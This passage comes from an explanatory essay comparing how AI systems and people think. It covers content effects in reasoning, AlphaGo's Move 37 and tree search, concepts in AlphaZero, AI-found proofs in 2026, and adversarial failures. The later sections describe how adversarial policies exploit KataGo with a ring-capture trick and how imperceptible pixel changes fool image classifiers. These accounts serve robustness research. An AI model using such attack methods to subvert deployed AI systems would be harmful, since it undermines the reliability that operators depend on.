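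This is mainly evidence about representation. It shows that later steps in the network use the structure, but the researchers didn't try to identify which steps produce it. How closely this makes models resemble people also depends on whether human thought uses symbols, which is still disputed. Symbol-like states also don't guarantee the flexibility that people expect from symbols. In earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences where the word "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

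### Traces of next-word prediction

McCoy has also argued that language models still show the effects of being trained to predict the next word. In 2023, he and several colleagues tested GPT-4 on ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "dog" becomes "qbt". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely. A program that just shifted each letter back would do equally well on both.

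The group later tested o1, a model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason and released in 2024. It was much more accurate but still did better when the answer was likely text. This is consistent with the later evidence of symbol-like structure, since a model can keep track of each letter's position and still be biased towards probable words.

People also reason unevenly, though critics of language models often treat this kind of unevenness as a sign that models only match patterns. Content effects appear both in judging whether a conclusion follows and in the Wason selection task, where people choose which cards to turn over to check an "if" rule. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) found that both people and several models did better on this task when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary.

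### Pattern matching in people

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 46 language models with people on short everyday scenarios. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali (it is still north). People answered such questions correctly 64% of the time when they involved distant things such as cities, and 58% when they involved nearby things such as paintings. Models also found the nearby ones harder. Someone who reasons only from an abstract understanding of compass directions should find both versions equally easy.

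The 142 people in the main group averaged 71% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemma-4-12b matched their pattern of difficulty best, with a correlation of 0.89 across question types, although it answered only 61% correctly. A second group of 70 people later retried the questions they had got wrong. They tended to repeat their mistakes and wrote justifications for them, so inattention can't explain all of their errors.

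Some of the differences were very large. When told that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee gets colder. When the story had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder. People may have assumed that the story mentioned the stove because Ali was going to heat the stew, which would be a reasonable guess about the storyteller's meaning. But that guess depends on knowing what people usually do with stew, so the content still affects the answer.

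Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause of the similarity inside the models. They examined attention heads, the components that move information between words. They replaced each head's activity with its activity on a slightly different version of the question. Some versions changed the correct answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". Others changed only an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They called a head content-sensitive if the irrelevant changes had relatively more effect on the model's answer through that head, and abstraction-sensitive if the relevant changes did.

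Switching off the most content-sensitive heads made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive ones had less effect than switching off heads at random. Combined results from 15 models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns.

Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off can disrupt everything that comes later. Doing so also reduced the models' accuracy more, and the researchers didn't match the randomly chosen comparison heads for depth. General damage could therefore explain some of the models' lost similarity to people. But the activity of content-sensitive heads also predicted which questions people would get wrong better than the activity of abstraction-sensitive heads did, and damage can't explain that result because it didn't involve switching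 anything off.

The evidence about people is less direct, because the researchers altered only the models. They infer that people also match patterns because people and models make similar errors, but similar errors can have different causes. So the study makes it more plausible that people and models follow the same procedure, but doesn't establish that they do.

If models can't really reason because irrelevant details affect their answers, then people often don't reason either. Such details can mislead people even when the rule is simple and they know it well. In earlier work by Lupyan, people who could correctly say what makes a number even often mistook 798 for odd. "Mere pattern matching" may therefore describe a good deal of ordinary human thought. Studdiford and Lupyan think this is a sensible way to handle everyday problems, where it's hard to know in advance which details matter.

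People and models don't always have to rely on it. People can notice their mistakes, or use diagrams and written methods for formal problems, and the models in the study also contained heads that tracked a question's abstract structure. The strongest models made fewer of the mistakes people make. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, and their answers were less like people's. The researchers didn't examine these models' internal activity, so they couldn't tell whether the improvement came from a different procedure or from better use of the same one.

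## Unexpected moves in games and proofs that are hard to follow

When an AI system outperforms people, experts sometimes find its work strange. The system may reason in a way people don't, or it may reason much as they do but look further ahead or ignore their habits. Board games are good for telling these possibilities apart, because researchers can inspect the program and then see whether people can learn to play the same way.

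### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, then one of the world's best players. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to Lee's stone on the fourth line. Professionals usually avoided this so early in a game because the opponent can reply along the fourth line and gain a lot of territory.

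Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators said no human would play the move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Lee had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

DeepMind's engineers put the probability of a person choosing Move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. This was an estimate from one of AlphaGo's own networks, which had learned to predict human moves from about 30 million examples by strong players on an online Go server. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, most of which are unlikely because they are bad, so Move 37 was remarkable for being good as well as unlikely.

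People can also find such moves. In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 turned a difficult position into a win, and DeepMind also estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. So an unexpected strong move is not a sure sign of non-human thinking.

AlphaGo's first network learned to predict the moves in human games. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Dean reports that this raised the copy's success rate against Pachi, an older Go program, from 11% to 85%, without any looking ahead. Another network learned from 30 million further self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. The later programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human games.

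During play, however, AlphaGo still used the network trained on human moves to suggest which moves to consider. That network rated move 37 as very unlikely, so AlphaGo could play the move only because its search could overcome that rating.

### How search finds an unlikely move

A game of Go has far too many possible continuations to check them all. With about 250 choices at each of 150 moves, there are roughly 10^360. AlphaGo used a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows one line of play, evaluates the position it reaches, and uses the result to update the estimated value of every move along the line. At each position on the way, it chooses the move with the highest score:

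score = estimated value + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

The estimated value is the average result of the lines the search has tried through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The prior is the probability the network assigned to the move before the search tried it. Each time the search tries a move counts as one visit, and total visits is the sum for all the moves in the position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits.

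Suppose *c* is 5, the prior is 0.0001, and the search has made 10,000 visits without trying this move. The bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05. After 100 visits, it would have been 0.005. A longer search therefore gives an unlikely move a better chance of being tried.

AlphaGo gave untried moves an initial estimated value of 0. If the current favourite has an estimated value of 0.02, a prior of 0.4 and 7,000 visits, the unlikely move scores slightly higher, so the search tries it.

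| Move | Estimated value | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.02 | 7,000 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| Unlikely move, untried | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Unlikely move, after a good result | 0.30 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.325 |
| Unlikely move, after a bad result | −0.10 | 1 | 0.025 | −0.075 |

After a good result, the search keeps returning to the move. The bonus is less than 0.005 after ten visits, so only good results can keep the score high. If the opponent has a strong reply, further visits will probably find it, and the average will fall until the favourite is ahead again. If there is no such reply, the visits accumulate, and AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. After a bad result, the search would not return to the move until total visits reached about 355,000, assuming that the favourite's score stayed the same.

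This partly resembles how strong players say they think, using intuition to pick a few moves and then reading ahead to test them. But no person can test thousands of lines and keep an exact average for each move.

### Three explanations for a strange strong move

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. A strong move that looks strange to people could therefore come from deeper calculation, reasoning that isn't bound by human convention, or concepts that people lack.

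Each explanation should leave different evidence. If a program's advantage is deeper calculation, the program should get much weaker when it can't search, and people who see the continuation should understand the move but still be unable to find others like it. If people were only following a convention, they should be able to adopt the new moves quickly. If they lack a concept, they should need examples to learn it but then be able to use it in positions they haven't seen.

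Deeper calculation clearly improves play. In DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the program had a rating of 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, the same network had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. But a network that plays at that level without looking ahead has also learned to judge positions well. Calculation alone can't explain move 37, because the game lasted 211 moves and AlphaGo couldn't calculate to the end. It had to rely on a learned judgement that the resulting positions were good.

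For the same paper, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to learn. Copying people had apparently limited how well the program played, although the comparison can't show whether people lacked concepts or just had bad habits.

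AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations they didn't use. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In a 2022 paper in *PNAS*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. They took positions from human games and calculated values for many concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. For each concept, they tested whether a weighted sum of the activity in one of the network's layers could predict its value in positions not used to fit the weights. They repeated this for different layers and at different points in training.

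Many of the concepts became much easier to predict as AlphaZero learned. AlphaZero learned without human games, so this is good evidence for the convergence argument, although the world it shares with people here is only the rules of chess.

AlphaZero's play developed in a less human way. In early recorded chess games, people nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn, and over the centuries they tried a greater variety of first moves. AlphaZero started by trying all the first moves about equally and gradually settled on a few.

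The method has a similar limitation to predicting brain activity from a language model. Being able to read a concept off the network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it to choose moves. The researchers also chose the concepts in advance, so they could find many that people have but few that people lack. Schut and colleagues, who include McGrath, point out this restriction and note that the earlier work ignored AlphaZero's search.

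### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts the earlier study would have missed. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out irrelevant information. They represented each concept as a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer of the network. A position's score for a concept is the weighted sum of the activity the position produces in those units.

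They found concepts behind AlphaZero's plans in several steps:

1. Take a position and compare a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one that it rejected.
2. Find weights that give the positions in the preferred line higher scores than those in the rejected line. Of all the weights that do this, choose those with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which makes most of them zero.
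3. Keep the concept only if examples of it help another program, which doesn't yet know it, to choose better moves in new positions.
4. Keep it only if it contains information found in the network's states for AlphaZero's own games but not in those for human games.

The researchers then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. In one, most players would capture on the h-file with a rook and keep attacking on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side.

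Four top grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often than before. This suggests they had learned something general, since they couldn't have memorised the answers to new puzzles.

Four players is a very small sample. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The study also compares each player only with their own earlier performance, so practice or an easier second set of puzzles could explain some of the improvement.

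Even if the grandmasters did learn new concepts, the study can't show whether people had lacked those concepts or had only avoided them, because the researchers counted both as superhuman knowledge. The novelty check doesn't separate these cases either. It compares only games, and a player may understand an idea but never use it because every teacher advises against it.

The researchers' own description of the concepts better fits the explanation that AlphaZero is free of human conventions. They report that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break traditional principles of play. They suspect that people learn to expect certain ideas to matter in certain positions, while AlphaZero has no such expectations. If so, AlphaZero shares many of its concepts with human players but combines them in ways that they wouldn't consider.

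### How Go players changed after 2016

Professional Go provides a much larger test, since thousands of players could study the programs' moves. In a 2023 *PNAS* paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice.

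The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then improved after AI became superhuman. The players also departed more often from sequences played in earlier games, and their new moves were better than new moves had been before.

Part of the improvement could come from memorising the programs' most common openings. Because a program also did the scoring, copying a program would raise a player's score even if the player didn't understand the moves. But the increase in novelty suggests that the players were also experimenting.

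For decades, Go teachers discouraged players from invading an opponent's corner at the start of the game, because it gives the opponent a strong wall of stones facing the centre. AlphaGo's successors did it often, and within a few years professionals did too. The professionals already knew how to play the invasion and what each side gained from it, but they came to value the wall less.

Professionals now play many of the programs' openings, but they have found the programs' deeper calculation harder to learn and still lose to the programs in ordinary games. However, people have found traps that beat the programs.

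### The proofs of 2026

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this proof might be mathematics' Move 37. Unlike AlphaGo's move, which came without reasons, a proof consists of reasons, each following from earlier ones. Mathematicians who can't follow a proof can still look at the steps and ask what makes them hard.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only very slightly faster than *n* itself, but the disproof shows that some arrangements have more such pairs than he thought possible. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had resolved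 a fairly famous problem.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. If an outside force pushes the fluid in a certain way, its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Landymore reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense* (2026) that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, equivalent to about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

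On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x*.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several separate programs then checked the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof,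 assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### Is it just too long?

Length is the most obvious obstacle to following a proof, but how much it matters depends on whether the proof has to be that long. If it doesn't, a shorter version should be much easier to follow.

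Alpöge first mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he later called this figure a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he expected most of it to be unnecessary.

Volunteers first tried to shorten the Lean code automatically by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this removed only about 8% of the code, and that the shortened version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the code, and most of the rest built the mathematical tools it needed.

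Then Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the proof with Claude. One new version has about 300,000 lines of code and includes a guide for readers. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

These results are compatible because code can be used without being necessary. A traveller who goes from London to Oxford by way of Edinburgh has no unused miles to cut, but could shorten the journey by taking a more direct road. Most of the original length came from the route that Claude and Alpöge happened to take.

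Jay estimates that the shortest version would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This uses the joke figure of 250,000 pages. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Both estimates are rough, because compact code packs more into each line.

Human proofs can also be too long for almost anyone to follow in full. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical structures that describe symmetry. Roughly a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof over several decades, in hundreds of articles totaling about 15,000 pages. Hardly anyone has understood all of it. The proof is a quarter as long as Alpöge's written version, but probably much longer than the rewritten one would be.

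The important difference between the two proofs is that every part of the classification had an author who understood it and could answer questions, while most parts of the Riemann proof had no such person when it came out. Alpöge himself admitted that he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics.

People's first proofs can also be needlessly long. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations. Most mathematicians ignored his work, which had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824.

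### Is it badly explained?

The original Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had more than 175,000 files, and only one contained comments. OpenAI also published a paper on the problem, but Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI in his own work, said that it "is not written for humans". He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, also found it very hard to get any human understanding from the proof.

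The mathematician Terence Tao describes AI's record in explaining mathematics as "decidedly mixed". In his experience, it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. This could be a real difference from human mathematicians, who have a sense of what their readers will find difficult. But a poor explanation doesn't show that AI found the argument in an unfamiliar way, because people can also explain ordinary ideas badly.

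If the proof was hard to follow mainly because it was badly explained, better explanations should quickly make it easier to understand. Within ten days of its release, people had produced several. McBurnett describes a 265-page account that Michael Rubinstein had three AI systems write under his direction, and a 73-page one in which Jimmie Adriazola and Claude list the steps they took on trust. The speed of this work suggests that much of the difficulty lay in length and presentation, though the steps taken on trust show that not all of it did.

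### Does it contain new ideas?

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into 14 components and shows where the difficulty lies. The argument starts with an upper limit on a certain weighted sum over primes, which holds throughout ranges from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2) for arbitrarily large *Y*. A zero of the zeta function with a real part greater than 1/2 would contradict this limit, so there can't be one. The relevant zeros come in mirror-image pairs around 1/2, so none can have a smaller real part either. All of them must therefore have a real part of exactly 1/2, as Riemann proposed.

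The atlas describes the last two steps as well understood. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the limit. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but omits the proof of one arithmetic bound it needs, so a hard part remains even though the derivation is short.

Alpöge traces the central idea to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that was zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 600 has at most 600 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a twentyfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 30 solutions. The idea is hard to apply to whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

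The Riemann proof imitates the repetitions with a chain of theta lifts, established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude astonished Alpöge by proposing a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*. The strategy and tools were known, but apparently nobody had tried them at this scale. This resembles the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found, in which AlphaZero combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

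In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compared the breadth of five proofs written in Lean by sorting their steps into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the other four, three of which were by people. When one of its steps relied on another, the two belonged to different fields 29% of the time, also the highest share among the five.

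Zador cautions that he isn't a mathematician and that software generated the results, partly from file names. The Riemann code also had to include many tools that Lean's standard library lacked, which could make the proof look broader than it is. But the result agrees with the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's impression that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

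Breadth of knowledge may help AI systems with proofs as deeper calculation helps them with games. No person has mastered every field of mathematics, but a language model is trained on the literature of all of them. AlphaGo seems a better comparison for Claude's approach than the one Zador makes, to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of positions. A proof has far too many possible steps to try one after another, so a system needs a good sense of which ones are worth trying.

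Alpöge worked with Claude on this proof for months and chose the overall direction, though he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof therefore reflects human judgement as well as AI reasoning. The Navier–Stokes proof may reflect less human judgement, since OpenAI's agents found it in a few days.

In March 2026, Tao said proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. In late November, Williams thought it was too early to say whether the proof contained ideas that would be useful elsewhere. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof".

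Some of this disagreement is about what counts as new. The proof almost certainly contains new combinations of known tools, but nobody has yet identified a concept in it that mathematicians couldn't previously have expressed. Lean makes such a concept less likely to stay hidden, since every definition in the code has to build on earlier ones. But a definition can be formally clear without anyone seeing why it is useful, and a new concept could be spread across many definitions that nobody has yet recognised as related.

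### What people want from a proof

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected on the day of the announcement that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. That objection was fair at the time, and the later explanations only partly answer it. The association also held that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. This objection is much weaker, because several independent programs have checked every step, which is more scrutiny than people have given to most long proofs.

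The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. An ordinary proof gives mathematicians reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle each of them could work through it alone. A formal proof that nobody understands can show that the theorem is true, but it doesn't convey the ideas that make it true.

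De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians often have to trust one another about tools outside their own field, and that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. The contrast is therefore less sharp in practice. A mathematician who cites the classification of finite simple groups also relies on other people. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is most convincing as an account of why mathematicians value proofs. It isn't a reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians may later come to understand a proof that is unintelligible today.

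Zador links the feeling of understanding to compression. People feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads, but a theory too big for this may work just as well. On this view, whether a proof is intelligible depends partly on the size of the reader's memory, so a proof could seem alien to people even if every step were familiar.

Proving a theorem used to be good evidence that someone understood it, but AI can now produce proofs without adding to anyone's understanding. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, therefore proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have traditionally received it for solving open problems. Tao similarly wants more credit for giving a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge takes the difficulty of following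 the proof as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If so, they could use the current proof to look for those concepts.

A readable proof can also be wrong. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 false statements, and that the whole argument relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

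## Failures that no competent person would make

An AI system's strange failures are better evidence that it thinks differently from humans than its strange successes are. Greater strength can explain a surprisingly good move, but not why a program misses something a beginner would notice.

A single odd mistake doesn't show that a system reasons differently from people, because experts make them too. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz, a threat he would normally have seen at once. A failure is better evidence of a different way of thinking if it recurs whenever the same situation does, if more time doesn't fix it, and if people in that situation avoid it. Such a failure can be important even if it is too rare to affect error consistency.

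### A ring of stones in Go

In Go, stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Beginners learn to count liberties and look for eyes.

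KataGo is the strongest Go program with publicly available code, and it learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the attacker. A simple restriction on passing stopped this. The researchers then trained another attacker against the restricted program. This attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones join up in a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before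 the capture.

The table shows how often the attacker beat KataGo without the restriction on passing, by the number of visits, or search steps, KataGo made before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any person, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Extra search probably helps so little because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, a line of play that ignores the danger looks fine until the search reaches the capture.

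The attacker loses to amateurs, so it can't be winning through superior play. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick to beat several other leading programs.

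### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. The original attacker gradually stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a repaired version of KataGo, and it won 47% of games when that version used 4,096 search visits per move. It still won by capturing a ring of stones.

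In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair after KataGo had trained on many more such positions. A new attacker that built a larger, oblong ring beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo was using 65,536 visits. Another attacker, which built no ring, beat an earlier version. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit when the rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing.

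The researchers also spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo rarely lost to the earlier attackers. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, and it won 81% of games against the final KataGo playing with 512 visits per move.

Another possible cause was KataGo's convolutional design, in which information spreads from each point on the board to its neighbours. A network that counts liberties by passing totals along a group might get the right answer for a line of stones, but count some liberties twice when the total comes back round a ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a professional-level program that used a vision transformer instead, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

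Researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, misjudging one doesn't lose games, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

The rings in these attacks differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor, and it's easy to explain to a novice how to defend against all the attacks. But KataGo kept failing on new variants after training on many examples of old ones. This suggests that KataGo represents the rings differently from people, who have a general idea of a surrounded ring that it apparently lacks.

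The comparison between KataGo and people isn't entirely fair. KataGo's weights stay fixed during a match, whereas a person who lost a large ring would watch for it in the next game. People may also have weaknesses that nobody has found, because nobody can search for them by playing huge numbers of games against a frozen copy of a person. These differences explain why the attackers could find the trick, but not why KataGo learned less about rings from so much practice than a novice learns from a short explanation.

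### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*, explains that Shin started each game with an advantage of two stones on the board because the organisers accepted that the AI was stronger.

The two handicap stones were worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news brief.

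*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game heavily after an unexpected early move by KataGo. In the second, Shin used a strategy that had taken more than a month to prepare, starting with a long corner sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin thought for a while that the game was lost, but played the endgame accurately and won by 4.5 points. Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. Another automatically generated brief, DoNews' *申真谞2比1逆转击败KataGo夺冠*, identifies move 80 as decisive.

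If the head start was worth 17 points, KataGo gained about 12.5 points on Shin in the second game and 5.5 in the third. It therefore outplayed Shin even in the games it lost. 羊城晚报 similarly concludes that people are still at a clear disadvantage, and that a strong player's best chance is to avoid fights and protect the lead. Shin got his second win this way rather than by exploiting a known blind spot, and the match isn't evidence about whether KataGo still misjudges rings.

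Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo with the ring trick before Shin beat it, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first person to do so. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play. An amateur who knew the trick had beaten an earlier version even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

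### Images with invisible changes

Image classifiers can fail because of changes that people can't see. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a tiny alteration to a picture could make a network label it as something else. In a famous example by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99% confidence after a change too small to notice. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial images.

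An attacker who has access to the network can calculate, for each number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would favour the wrong label. The attacker then shifts every number slightly in that direction. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each one by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, all the effects add up and the total moves by

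150,528 × 0.1 × 1/255 ≈ 59

Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.15. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can build up in a similar way.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of these failures happen because the network relies on real patterns that people don't notice. Suppose each picture *x* has a label *y*, either 1 or −1, and *f*(*x*) measures some feature of the picture. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, because it then helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that classifiers learn many features that are useful but not robustly useful.

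To test this, they took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one so that a network gave it a wrong label. They then recorded the wrong label as correct, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labeled a cat. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network got 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. When they replaced each category with the next one in a list, so that what people could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer, it still got 44% right.

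The new network must have learned this from the invisible changes, so they contained real information about what cats and dogs look like in photographs. Preetum Nakkiran later constructed adversarial images that fooled a network but contained no such useful information, so the explanation doesn't cover every case. Where it does apply, the network is using good evidence that people can't see. It has learned from the data, but it represents images differently from people.

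People also seem somewhat sensitive to these changes. Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures only for a moment, but in a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, people could look for as long as they liked. They saw two versions of a picture, each altered to push networks towards a different label, and had to choose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Their choices matched the networks' slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. However, a slight preference in a forced choice is very different from confidently calling a panda a gibbon.

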